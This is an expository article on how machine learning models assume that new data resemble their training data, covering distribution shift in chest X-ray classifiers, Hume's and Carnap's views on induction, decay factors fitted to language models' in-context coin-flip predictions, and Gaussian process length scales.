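# How strongly a model assumes that test data resemble training data, how to measure it, and why the assumption fails under distribution shift

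## What it means for a model to assume that new data resemble old data

Machine learning fits a mathematical function, called the model, to recorded cases, called the training data, so that people can use it on new cases. A classifier is a model that outputs a category or a probability for one. Using a model on new cases makes sense only if they resemble the training data in the respects that matter for prediction. The uniformity assumption, whether stated or built in, is that they do. Philosophers have argued over this assumption since the eighteenth century, and engineers run into it whenever they use a model somewhere other than where its data were collected.

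Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They then tested it on unseen X-rays from the same hospital and on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it; guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at the NIH. At a third site, in Indiana, it was 0.756, but with only 39 pneumonia cases there, the 95% confidence interval (0.674 to 0.838) is too wide to tell whether performance fell. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*,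 later trained seven network designs on each of four large public X-ray collections and again found that performance dropped substantially outside the collection used for training.

### Distributions and exchangeability

Let x be an X-ray and y its label, 1 for pneumonia and 0 for none. A distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination. The training data come from the training distribution, and the data on which people use the model come from the test distribution. These terms can be confusing because the "test set" usually comes from the training distribution. Zech and colleagues, for example, set aside 20% of the Mount Sinai patients before training. Those patients' X-rays are in-distribution data for the Mount Sinai model, while the NIH X-rays are out-of-distribution data.

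Statisticians call data i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed, when each case is a separate draw from one and the same distribution. Writing z for a pair (x, y), this means

p(z₁, …, zₙ) = p(z₁) × … × p(zₙ),

with the same p in every factor. Either half of the condition can fail without the other. The Mount Sinai collection holds 42,396 X-rays from 12,904 patients, and two X-rays of one patient resemble each other, so they are not independent. That is a good reason to keep all of a patient's X-rays on the same side of the split, as Zech and colleagues did. Moving to the NIH breaks the "identically distributed" half.

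Exchangeability is a weaker condition than i.i.d. and requires only that the order of the observations makes no difference to their joint probability. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but not every exchangeable sequence is i.i.d. Suppose a hospital's pneumonia rate is either 10% or 30%, each equally likely, and nobody knows which. A positive X-ray followed by a negative one has probability (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 2 = 0.15, and the reverse order has the same probability, so the sequence is exchangeable. But the X-rays are not independent, because they share an unknown rate. The first is positive with probability 0.20. If it is positive, the higher rate becomes more likely, and the probability that the second is positive rises to 0.25.

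### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions. The joint distribution can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), and shifts are usually classified by which factor has changed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while p(y|x), the probability of the label given the input, stays the same. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average and most of its X-rays came from portable machines, while the NIH's patients averaged 47. If a given X-ray would receive the same label in either place, only the mix of X-rays has changed. Such differences are common in medicine. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared three intensive-care data sets in pairs and found that, in each pair, between 18 and 29 of 48 patient measurements differed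 markedly.

Label shift, also known as prior probability or prevalence shift, is a change in how common each label is, while the cases within each label look the same as before. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the X-rays at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. If only the prevalence differed, Bayes' theorem implies that the odds of pneumonia for any given X-ray would be lower at the NIH by a factor of (0.342/0.658) / (0.012/0.988), or about 43. An X-ray with a 50% probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai would have a probability of about 2.3% at the NIH. Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold at each site to catch 95% of the pneumonia cases. Of the X-rays that the Mount Sinai model flagged, 48% had the label at Mount Sinai and 1.4% at the NIH. The lower prevalence alone would have reduced that figure to about 2%, even if the false-positive rate had stayed the same.

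Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so the same input can get a different label. Mount Sinai's labelling software counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the NIH's. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) looked at NIH X-rays that other groups had relabelled. For pneumonia, agreement on the positive cases was as low as 10% by the F1 score, where 100% is a perfect match. They concluded that differences in labels, more than differences in images, explain why X-ray models perform poorly at other hospitals. Part of their argument is that models did well across hospitals on some findings, such as an enlarged heart, and erratically on others, which the researchers would not expect if only the images had changed. The relabelling is stronger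 evidence than this uneven performance, because a new scanner could easily make faint findings harder to detect while affecting conspicuous ones less.

Real changes in data mix the three kinds of shift. Zech and colleagues attribute Mount Sinai's very high pneumonia rate partly to sicker patients and partly to the looser labelling, so some of the apparent label shift in their data is concept shift.

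### Hume's principle, and whether there is only one

The general form of the uniformity assumption comes from David Hume. In 1739 he wrote that if reason produced our expectations, it would rely on the principle that instances we have not experienced "must resemble those, of which we have had experience". He then argued that no reasoning supports this principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents his argument as a dilemma. Pure logic cannot establish the principle, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from past to future cases already relies on it.

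In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, Ratti treats the principle that the future resembles the past as the starting point of any classifier, because without it past cases would have no bearing on the next one. He adds that the principle is far too weak to yield a prediction, since past and future can be alike in indefinitely many ways, so something else has to narrow down which similarities to expect.

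The philosopher Samir Okasha, following Elliott Sober, objects more radically that even if every inductive inference rests on some assumption about how the unobserved resembles the observed, they need not all rest on the same one, just as everyone has a mother but no one woman is everyone's mother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far, which is no reason to expect the same of the next. Nelson Goodman's riddle about which predicates to project raises the same problem. If Okasha is right, Hume's circle becomes a regress, in which each inference rests on its own empirical premise and each premise on a further inference. Philosophers disagree about whether a regress is any better. One reply to Okasha is that inferences that share no premise may still share a rule, such as Bayesian updating, and then trying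 to justify the rule leads back to circularity.

Okasha's description fits the pneumonia detector well. Moving the detector to the NIH relies on at least three separate premises: that diseased lungs look alike on both hospitals' machines, that pneumonia is about equally common in both, and that both sets of labels mean the same thing by "pneumonia". Any of these can be false while the others hold, and each takes different evidence to check. So we can't say how strongly the model assumes uniformity without specifying in what respect. Okasha's objection has less force for the network itself, which starts from pixels and labels, with no information about scanners or admission policies that could supply specific premises. The network relies mostly on something close to a general rule, that similar X-rays get similar scores. But that rule yields no scores until something determines which X-rays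 count as similar, and that depends on the specific premises.

### When do two data sets come from different distributions?

All these definitions refer to "the" distribution behind a data set. In *Projection and Projectability*, the philosopher Corfield asks what that could mean. Saying that a sample comes from a distribution seems to presuppose a stable random process, such as a coin-tossing device whose settings stay fixed while the sample accumulates. It is not obvious that a hospital's archive comes from such a process, or that Tolstoy's writings do, an example Corfield takes from Peter Grünwald.

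For Bruno de Finetti, a probability distribution expresses a person's beliefs rather than a fact about the world. As Corfield reconstructs his position, de Finetti could treat the training data as exchangeable and the test data as exchangeable, but not the two together. He would assign the same probability to the Mount Sinai X-rays in any order, but a different one if some were swapped with NIH X-rays. If the pooled X-rays were exchangeable, no classifier could do better than chance at telling which hospital an unseen one came from. Zech and colleagues trained a classifier to do this, and it correctly identified the hospital for 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai X-rays and 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays.

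Near-perfect separation does not mean that the difference matters for pneumonia. One clue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. This fits Corfield's second point, that whether there is a shift depends on the variables someone chose to record. He imagines a digit-recognition task in which the top left pixel is dark in 80% of the training images and 20% of the test images but is irrelevant to the digit. Dropping the pixel removes the shift. If the inputs include the place and time of observation, however, all learning faces covariate shift. Dropping variables is not enough by itself, since mapping every image to a single point would remove all shift but also all information. The remaining variables must also keep a stable relation to the label, and judging whether they do takes background knowledge.

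### Three things "assumption" can mean

People who write that a model "assumes" its test data resemble its training data may mean any of three things.

They may mean an assumption that a mathematical guarantee requires. For example, Hoeffding's inequality says that if n held-out cases are i.i.d., then with probability at least 1 − δ the accuracy measured on them lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the model's true accuracy on that distribution. For 8,388 cases, the size of the Mount Sinai test set, and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. (Repeat patients make the real margin somewhat wider.) The assumption here is the theorem's condition that the cases are i.i.d. If they aren't, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply, and the network's outputs don't change. *Human Induction in Machine Learning* (Spelda and Stritecky) points out that i.i.d. sampling and exchangeability are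 claims about the world, so citing a theorem that needs them cannot justify expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones.

A model's assumptions can also mean those built into its learning procedure. Zech and colleagues shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, treating finer detail as unnecessary, and started from a network already trained on ordinary photographs. Such choices make up an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule to another when both fit the training data. No learner can do without one. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half when averaged over all logically possible sequences of events with equal weight. An inductive bias can be wrong even without distribution shift. For example, shrinking the X-rays could erase a faint sign of disease, whichever hospital they came from.

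In the remaining sense, a trained model assumes whatever would have to be true of the new data for its outputs to be right. Suppose the Mount Sinai network gives an NIH X-ray a probability of 0.5. That output is right only if half of such X-rays at the NIH carry the label, but under the label shift worked out above, only about one in forty-four would. Anyone can identify an assumption of this kind from the model's inputs and outputs, without knowing how it was trained. It is also distinct from the inductive bias, because the same training procedure can produce models that assume different things. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks on the same data by the same procedure, varying only the random starting point, the networks' agreement beyond chance was between 75% and 86%.

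### Commitment without belief

A model can be committed to an assumption without holding a view. For example, a straight line fitted to the lung capacity of people aged 20 to 60 also gives a value for age 90. That value is right only if the trend continues past 60, but the model contains no statement of that assumption, only an intercept and a slope.

Philosophers of logic have long distinguished accepting a statement of a rule from using the rule. In a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a tortoise accepts p, accepts that p implies q, and even accepts the further premise that anyone who grants both should grant q, but still will not conclude q. A trained network does the opposite, applying a rule that is not stated anywhere. Hume thought people often do something similar, as when they see a flame and expect heat out of custom, without any argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of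 Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* connects this with Bertrand Russell's distinction between what causes an expectation of uniformity and what gives reasonable ground for it. Training on Mount Sinai's X-rays causes the network's output on an NIH X-ray but gives no ground for trusting that output, so the people who deploy the model have to find one. Spelda and Stritecky separate the human prediction that a new site will be like the old one from the generalisation that the model has learned, and argue that measured accuracy carries over to the new site only if the human prediction is correct.

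A larger model might still have a belief-like state about where its inputs come from, meaning an internal state that varies with the evidence about their source and changes the model's outputs accordingly. Finding out whether it does requires examining the model's internals.

### The vocabulary of model internals

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it turns an input into an output. They change with every input, whereas the weights are learned during training and then stay fixed.

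Attention heads are components of transformers, the type of network used for large language models. For each position in a text, a head gives every earlier position a weight and copies information from those positions in proportion to their weights. The pneumonia network is an older type and has no attention heads.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, such as the hospital an X-ray came from. If the probe works on new inputs, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use that information.

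Ablation tests whether a model uses a particular component. Researchers disable the component, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and compare the model's outputs before and after. If the outputs differ, they depend on that component, at least for the inputs tried.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) show in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* that a network's activations can contain information that its outputs don't use. In the two chest X-ray networks they examined, the final layer turns a list of 1,024 activations, h, into outputs Wh + b. Adding any vector δ with Wδ = 0 to h changes the activations but not the outputs. They made six such changes, and all 18 outputs stayed the same to within 4.09 × 10⁻¹⁴. A monitor computed from the activations raised an alarm all six times, while one computed from the outputs never did. An internal difference is therefore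 part of what a model's predictions imply only if it affects those predictions, so measurement has to start with how the predictions behave. Four parts of the uniformity assumption can be measured this way.

| Part | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Weight of past cases | How much do the cases already observed, recent or old, count in the next prediction? |
| Distance | How far from the training data does a prediction still rely on them? |
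| Pattern | Which of the regularities that fit the training data does the model carry over to new cases? |
| Expected accuracy | How often do the model's confidence figures imply that it will be right on new data, and how far is that from the truth (the confidence gap)? |

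## How strongly past cases decide the next prediction

Suppose two people see a coin land heads 8 times in 10 flips. One might put the chance of heads on the next flip at 80%, while the other, convinced beforehand that the coin was close to fair, might say 60%. They differ only in how much weight they give the ten flips relative to their starting guess. In 1952 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap published a family of prediction rules in which a single number controls this weighting.

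### Carnap's prior weight

Suppose every case belongs to one of k kinds, and that s_i of the s cases observed so far belong to kind i. Carnap's rule gives the next case a probability of

(s_i + λ/k) / (s + λ)

of belonging to kind i. David Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, explains the prior weight λ as the size of a fictitious sample, divided equally among the kinds, that the rule adds to the real one. For 8 heads in 10 flips, λ = 0 gives 8/10 = 0.80, λ = 2 gives 9/12 = 0.75 and λ = 20 gives 18/30 = 0.60. The prediction is always a weighted average of the observed frequency and the starting guess 1/k, with weights s/(s + λ) and λ/(s + λ), so the data and the starting guess count equally once s reaches λ.

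In the limit of infinite λ, the prediction is 1/k whatever the past outcomes. This rule still treats the flips as exchangeable, so exchangeability alone does not make past cases count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the general result that exchangeability, together with the axioms of probability and a requirement that nothing possible has probability zero, implies only that seeing one more head never lowers the probability of heads. Guaranteeing that the probability rises requires a further assumption, which any finite λ supplies.

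Even a modest λ creates a considerable bias towards uniform sequences. With λ = 2, the probability of four heads in a row, before any tosses are seen, is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5, while any particular sequence with two heads and two tails, such as heads, tails, heads, tails, has probability 1/30. With a coin known to be fair, each would have probability 1/16. For a coin, λ = 2 gives the same measure Carnap proposed in 1950. He presented its bias towards uniform sequences as a replacement for the traditional principle that nature is uniform. He thought the bias needed no proof from experience because it was part of the logic of confirmation, not a claim about nature.

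### Which λ predicts best

Whether a given λ predicts well does depend on nature, however. Let r_i be the true frequency of kind i. The estimate for kind i misses r_i for two reasons. Chance variation in the sample contributes a variance of s r_i(1 − r_i)/(s + λ)², and the pull towards 1/k contributes a bias of λ(1/k − r_i)/(s + λ). Squaring the bias, adding the variance and summing over the kinds gives the expected squared error

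[s(1 − Σr_i²) + λ²(Σr_i² − 1/k)] / (s + λ)².

Its derivative with respect to λ has the same sign as λ(Σr_i² − 1/k) − (1 − Σr_i²), so the error is smallest at

λ = (1 − Σr_i²) / (Σr_i² − 1/k).

The sample size s has dropped out, so the same λ is best after ten flips and after a thousand.

The sum Σr_i² is the probability that two cases drawn at random are of the same kind, so it is a simple measure of how uniform the world is. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the sum is 0.68 and the best λ is 0.32/0.18, or about 1.8. For a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, the sum is 0.505 and the best λ is 0.495/0.005, or 99. The best λ is therefore smaller when the world is more uniform. For a fair coin, the best λ is infinite, because the starting guess is already right and the data can only add noise.

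A wrong λ can cause large errors when data are scarce. The figures below are the typical (root-mean-square) errors, in percentage points, of the estimated chance of heads after ten flips.

| Coin | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% heads | 12.6 | 11.7 | 20.4 |
| 55% heads | 15.7 | 13.1 | 6.2 |

The formula for the best λ requires the true frequencies, which are what the method is supposed to estimate. Lewis asked whether an inductive method could be used to select itself. He called a method immodest if it estimates its own accuracy to be at least as high as any rival's, and argued that nobody should trust a method that fails this test, since its own estimates favor another. He proved that, for any given sample, exactly one of Carnap's rules passes. But if the sample is empty or contains only one kind of outcome, that rule is λ = 0, which makes another head certain after a single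 head. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable and concluded that some assumption behind the proof had to be dropped, perhaps the use of squared error to measure accuracy.

Carnap at first treated the choice of an inductive method as a practical matter. In 1952 he compared a method to a car, which its owner replaces when a better one is available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later preferred to choose on theoretical grounds rather than from particular experiences. The practical approach works best for someone who has records of many similar coins and can find the λ that would have predicted them well. Using that λ on a new coin assumes that the coin comes from the same population as the recorded ones.

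### Why λ does not cover change over time

Carnap's rule uses only the counts, so the order of the cases cannot affect it. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50, the rule's expected estimate at the end is 50%, the same as if the two halves came in the opposite order. Changing λ does not fix this, because a small λ reduces the influence of the starting guess but still gives the first flip as much weight as the hundredth.

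The estimate responds more slowly to change as data accumulate, because after s cases each new one moves it by at most 1/(s + λ + 1). Suppose Mount Sinai had used Carnap's rule to keep a running estimate of its pneumonia rate, and the rate among new patients then dropped from 34.2% to the NIH's 1.2%. With 42,396 X-rays already counted, it would take about 117,000 more for the estimate to fall below 10%.

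Carnap required symmetry, which makes the order of cases irrelevant, only where the cases have the same logical standing. He excluded languages in which the names of the cases follow some mathematical structure. A numbered series of days or flips arguably has such a structure, so λ can set how much past cases count only after someone has decided that their position in time is irrelevant.

### The decay factor and its price

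A simple way to make the order of observations matter is to reduce the weight of every old observation whenever a new one arrives. For a coin, let α be the weighted number of heads and β the weighted number of tails, both starting at λ/2. After each flip, multiply both by a decay factor γ between 0 and 1, then add 1 to α for a head or to β for a tail. The estimated chance of heads is α/(α + β). A flip made m flips ago has weight γ^m. With γ = 1, this is Carnap's rule again. With γ below 1, the total weight levels off at 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9, and the starting values lose influence along with the old flips.

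The coin switches from 75% to 25% heads after 50 flips. At γ = 1, the expected estimate t flips after the switch is (37.5 + 0.25t)/(50 + t), ignoring the starting guess. It falls to one half at t = 50 and comes within five percentage points of the new rate at t = 450. At γ = 0.9, the expected estimate is very nearly 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9^t, which falls to one half after about 7 flips and comes within five points of the new rate after about 22.

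Decay makes the estimate noisier when the coin's heads rate doesn't change. Once the total weight has levelled off, the variance of the estimate for a steady coin with a heads rate of p is p(1 − p)(1 − γ)/(1 + γ). This equals the variance of a plain average of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) flips, or 19 flips for γ = 0.9. For a steady 75% coin, the estimate then has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, which more flips don't reduce. Without decay, the standard deviation is about 4 points after 100 flips and 1.4 after 1,000, and it keeps shrinking.

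For a sequence with one switch in 100 flips, the average squared error of the estimated heads rate is lowest, at about 0.023, when the decay factor γ is roughly 0.9. With no decay, the error is about 0.07, nearly all of it from the period after the switch. With γ = 0.3, it is about 0.10, because the estimate then depends on so few flips.

### Hazard rates

A fixed γ discounts the past at the same rate whether or not anything seems to have changed. An alternative is to assume that the process changes with some probability at each step, called the hazard rate h, and to estimate from the data when it changed. Before observing the flips, the probability that a flip from m steps ago came from the present process is (1 − h)^m, which equals the weight that a decay factor of γ = 1 − h would give it. Observing the flips can change this probability, but it doesn't change the weight under a fixed γ.

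Suppose a coin has two states, 75% heads and 25% heads, and changes state with probability 0.02 after each flip. An observer who knows this and is 98% sure that the coin is in its mostly-heads state puts the chance of heads at 74%. A tail is three times as likely in the mostly-tails state, so by Bayes' theorem each tail divides the odds on the mostly-heads state by three. The small chance of a change then moves the probability of that state slightly towards one half. After one tail the predicted chance of heads is 71%, and after two, three and four tails in a row it is 65%, 53% and 40%. A rule with γ = 0.98 would only go from 75% to 69% over the same four tails. The observer reacts faster because a run of tails is evidence that the state has changed, which makes the earlier flips less relevant.

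The observer also benefits from knowing what the coin could change into. Old conditions are worth remembering if they can return. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of systems that adapt to changing environments without retraining, notes that stale evidence can become useful again when an earlier regime returns. A decay rule has lost most of that evidence by then.

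### The decay factor of small language models

Large language models can adjust their predictions to examples in the input without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. Researchers can therefore give a model a list of coin flips and measure how much each flip affects the next prediction. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, using open models of up to about 8 billion parameters and recording the probabilities each model gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next word.

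They first asked the models for a coin flip without giving any examples, using 50 differently worded prompts. Every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt made little difference to models without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions), which still gave heads roughly 60% to 80% of the time whatever the stated bias. Examples worked better. On Llama-3.1-8B, including three flips in the prompt markedly improved the predictions, though even 100 flips did not make them fully match the coin's bias.

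The researchers measured how much old flips affected the models' predictions by using sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads was 75% for the first half and 25% for the second. They then searched for the γ that made the decay rule best match each model's predictions. Ordinary updating (γ = 1) did not explain the predictions, but a lower γ fitted some models almost perfectly. The last two columns of the table follow from the fitted γ. The latest flip's share of the total weight is 1 − γ, which is also the chance of heads the rule would give after a long run of tails followed by one head.

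| Model | Fitted γ | Share of the latest flip | Equivalent number of flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 69% | 1.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 67% | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 53% | 2.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 51% | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 31% | 5.5 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 12% | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 12% | 16 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 9% | 21 |

Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight and conclude that the models depart from Bayesian updating mainly through their poor starting guesses. This fits the models with the three highest values of γ, which are close to the best value for a sequence with one switch, but not the four values below 0.5. At those values, the latest flip outweighs all the earlier ones together, and the starting guess has almost no influence after five or six flips, so it can't explain the remaining error. Decay may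 also explain why 100 examples were not enough for Llama-3.1-8B, since at γ = 0.88 estimates for a 75% coin scatter by about 11 percentage points however long the prompt is.

The researchers also report that instruction tuning generally lowers γ. It lowered γ for Llama and Gemma but raised it for Mistral, and three pairs are too few for a general claim. The list of fitted values has no margins of error. Fitting one γ per model can also hide changes in how the model discounts past flips. If a model averaged over all the flips until a run of tails suggested a change, then dropped the old ones, its γ would be near 1 in the first half and much lower after the switch. A single fit would blend the two values. Fitting γ separately on steady sequences would distinguish this model from one that always discounts at the same rate.

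### A coin that does not change

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) supply part of what is missing by using coins that keep the same bias throughout. They showed seven models 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation, from coins with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads. After each turn, they asked for a prediction of the next flip and compared the probability the model assigned to heads with (1 + heads)/(2 + flips), which is Carnap's rule with λ = 2. The models are older ones from the 2024 Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters.

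Predictions for the three coins moved apart as the flips accumulated, more clearly in larger models. The updates were often the wrong size. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%, as a rule with a large λ would. Larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 100%, while the reference stayed well short of either. No λ can produce that second error, because Carnap's rule always gives a value between the observed frequency and 50%. Decay can't explain it on average either, because for a steady coin it makes the estimates noisier without systematically pushing them away from 50%.

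The wording of the question could explain some of the overshooting. A model asked to "Predict the next flip" and choose between two answers may put nearly all its probability on the likelier one, which is the best response if only one choice counts. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, this would look like an estimate near 100%. Some of the smaller models also gave visibly different predictions for the same flips when Samanta and colleagues put the whole sequence in a single prompt, so a λ or γ fitted to such a model reflects the input format as well as the model.

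### Tests that need no fitted formula

If a model treats the flips as exchangeable, reordering past flips doesn't change its next prediction, so reordering them is a direct test. Any exchangeable rule with a symmetric starting guess gives a 50% chance of heads on the next flip, whether it has seen ten heads followed by ten tails or ten tails followed by ten heads. A rule with γ = 0.9 gives about 26% when the heads came first and 74% when the tails came first.

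Another test checks whether a series of predictions has the martingale property, meaning that the expected value of the next prediction always equals the present one. Carnap's rule has this property. Let p be its probability of heads after s flips. Another head would raise the weighted number of heads from p(s + λ) to p(s + λ) + 1, and a tail would leave it unchanged. Since a head has probability p, the expected next prediction is [p(s + λ) + p]/(s + λ + 1), which equals p. The same holds for every Bayesian who treats the flips as exchangeable, because exchangeability gives the flip after next the same probability of heads as the next one.

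To apply the test to a language model, researchers can have the model continue a sequence many times, sampling each new flip from its own predictions, and check whether the average prediction drifts. Gupta and colleagues do not consider exchangeability in their experiment, but refer to Falck, Wang and Holmes, who in 2024 used martingales to study whether in-context learning is Bayesian.

If a model's predictions overshoot the observed frequency, they should drift as the model generates more data. Suppose a model has seen 75 heads in 100 flips and gives the next flip a 90% chance of heads. If we sample more flips from the model, about 90% will be heads, so the running frequency will rise, and the predictions will tend to rise with it. This drift means the predictions cannot come from Bayesian updating on exchangeable flips, whatever the prior.

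Decay, however, passes the martingale test. At γ = 0.9, with the total weight levelled off and a current prediction of 75%, a head raises the prediction to 77.5% and a tail lowers it to 67.5%. Weighting these by 0.75 and 0.25 gives 75% again, and the same holds for every γ. Passing the martingale test therefore doesn't show that a model gives old and new flips equal weight, which only the reordering test can show. But a model that overshoots on the basis of the counts alone would pass the reordering test, so both tests are needed to rule out both faults.

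If the process that produces the flips changes over time, a good predictor should be sensitive to their order and so fail the reordering test. Treating the flips as exchangeable would be a mistake in that case.

### Where the assumption about change comes from

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained small transformers on sequences that change partway through, so the right assumption about change was known exactly. In one experiment, each sequence had 30 pairs of an input x and a number y. Each y was a weighted sum of the parts of x, with one fixed set of weights up to the change point and another after it. During training, the change point was equally likely to be any position from 10 to 20.

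For each possible change point, the best possible predictor for such sequences fits the weights to the data after that point. It then averages the resulting predictions according to how well each change point explains the observed data. This is Bayesian model averaging. The researchers tested the transformers on 5,000 new sequences that all changed at position 12. Transformers given only the range of possible change points closely tracked the Bayesian average. Those given no information about the change point performed about the same, because every training sequence had changed within that range and they could learn the range from the data. In a second experiment, on sequences in which each state depends on the one before, transformers without any information about the change point again stayed close to the Bayesian average.

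Here too, allowing for a possible change made predictions less accurate. Before position 12, transformers that didn't know the change point made larger errors than those that did. Immediately after the change, the errors of the transformers that didn't know the change point were almost ten times the usual level, and these models needed several more observations to recover.

In a third variant, the weights after the change were nearly the negative of those before it. A transformer given the change point matched a method that estimates the old weights, reverses their signs and uses the result as a starting guess. Old cases were still as useful as before, but their influence had to be reversed. A decay factor can't do this because it can only shrink their influence.

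The architecture allowed all of these strategies, and the training sequences determined which one the transformers used. Training must also account for the difference between the fitted values of Llama-3.1-8B (0.88) and its instruction-tuned version (0.47), because the two have the same architecture. Gupta and colleagues, however, interpret the fitted values for language models as specific to each architecture. A plausible guess is that a language model's treatment of old evidence reflects how often things change in its training text, but nobody has tested this by varying the rate of change in a large text collection. Dudley and colleagues tested only change points inside the range used in training, so it is unknown how their transformers would handle a change at position 25. A Bayesian average limited to positions 10 to 20 would be wrong about such a change because it rules out changes outside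 that range.

People who know that a change is coming can sometimes supply the information a model is missing. Dudley and colleagues tested this on forecasts of infectious diseases in Thailand around policy changes. They gave a trained forecasting model the distance to the policy change as an extra input, without retraining it, and errors fell by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change.

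### Whether a fitted decay factor reveals a mechanism

A fitted γ may only summarise a curve, and the model need not multiply old evidence by 0.88 internally. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they do not claim the models are explicitly Bayesian. This concern is strongest for low values of γ, because a model that mostly repeats the latest flip and one that keeps a weighted record with a very short memory would both yield a low γ, and the two are hard to tell apart for coin flips.

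Some networks do contain a decay factor. *Learning to Adapt* (Qin, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) analyses gated linear attention, a variant of attention that keeps a running summary of the input and multiplies it by a forgetting factor before adding each new item. An item from m steps ago is therefore weighted by the factor raised to the power m, as in the decay rule. The paper shows that this variant has lower error than the same mechanism without forgetting on problems whose correct answer drifts over time. Its analysis uses one factor for all inputs, but the original design computes a separate factor for each item, so the network could in principle discount the past more heavily at some points than at others.

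The standard transformers that Gupta and colleagues tested have no such factor, so any decay has to come from what they learned. Their attention weights were uninformative. In a version of the experiment with one coin's flips in the middle of the sequence and another coin's on either side, the total attention on either coin's flips was almost uncorrelated with the quality of the model's estimate (correlations of 0.02 and −0.03).

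The transformer that Dudley and colleagues construct in their mathematical proof suggests one reason why. Its first layer gives equal attention to every past case, computing running totals. Later layers subtract the total up to a candidate change point from the total so far, which leaves only the recent cases. Someone who looked only at the first layer would conclude that old cases count fully, although they may have no effect on the output. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them, and nobody has looked for this arrangement in a language model. Induction heads, which continue earlier patterns in a text, are another candidate mechanism.

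How much the objection matters depends on what γ is used for. A summary is good enough for predicting how a model will respond to a switch if the value fitted on some sequences also predicts the model's outputs on others, such as sequences with the switch at flip 20 instead of 50, or with no switch. Gupta and colleagues report one value per model for one kind of sequence, so their results don't show how well each value predicts outputs on other kinds. If γ varied between kinds of sequence, predicting it for a new kind would require knowing what inside the model produces it.

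## How far from the training data a prediction still relies on it

X-rays differ in thousands of pixel values, unlike coin flips, which differ only in when they happened. A model that predicts from X-rays therefore also needs a rule for how much one case should affect the prediction for another, partly similar case. In Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method, the user specifies this rule. Neural networks have no explicit rule, so researchers have to reconstruct one from the trained weights or a record of training.

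### A similarity rule with a length scale

Before any data arrive, Gaussian process regression treats the unknown values at all inputs as jointly normal. Each value has a prior mean, usually zero, and a prior variance. A kernel, which is a function that gives the similarity of two inputs for the purpose of prediction, sets the correlation between any two values. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

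where ℓ is the length scale. Inputs much closer together than ℓ have a similarity near 1, and inputs several length scales apart have a similarity near 0.

Suppose the only training point is y = 1 at x = 0, measured without noise, and the prior variance is 1. The prediction at x is k(x, 0), with a variance of 1 − k(x, 0)². For a test point at x = 2, a length scale of 1 gives a prediction of 0.14 with a variance of 0.98, so the training point barely affects the prediction. A length scale of 4 gives a prediction of 0.88 with a variance of 0.22, which is close to the training value.

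As in Carnap's rule, the prediction is a weighted average of the observation and the starting guess, here with weights k and 1 − k. The observation's weight falls to one half at a distance of about 1.18 length scales, and this distance is a convenient measure of how far from its data the model still relies on them.

We can't tell from a single observation which length scale is right, because y = 1 at x = 0 is equally probable under both. A second observation of 0.9 at x = 2 would be 2.8 times as probable under ℓ = 4 as under ℓ = 1, while a value of −0.5 there would be 29 times as probable under ℓ = 1 as under ℓ = 4. People often choose the length scale that makes all the training data most probable. Using that length scale in a region without data assumes that the function varies just as quickly there.

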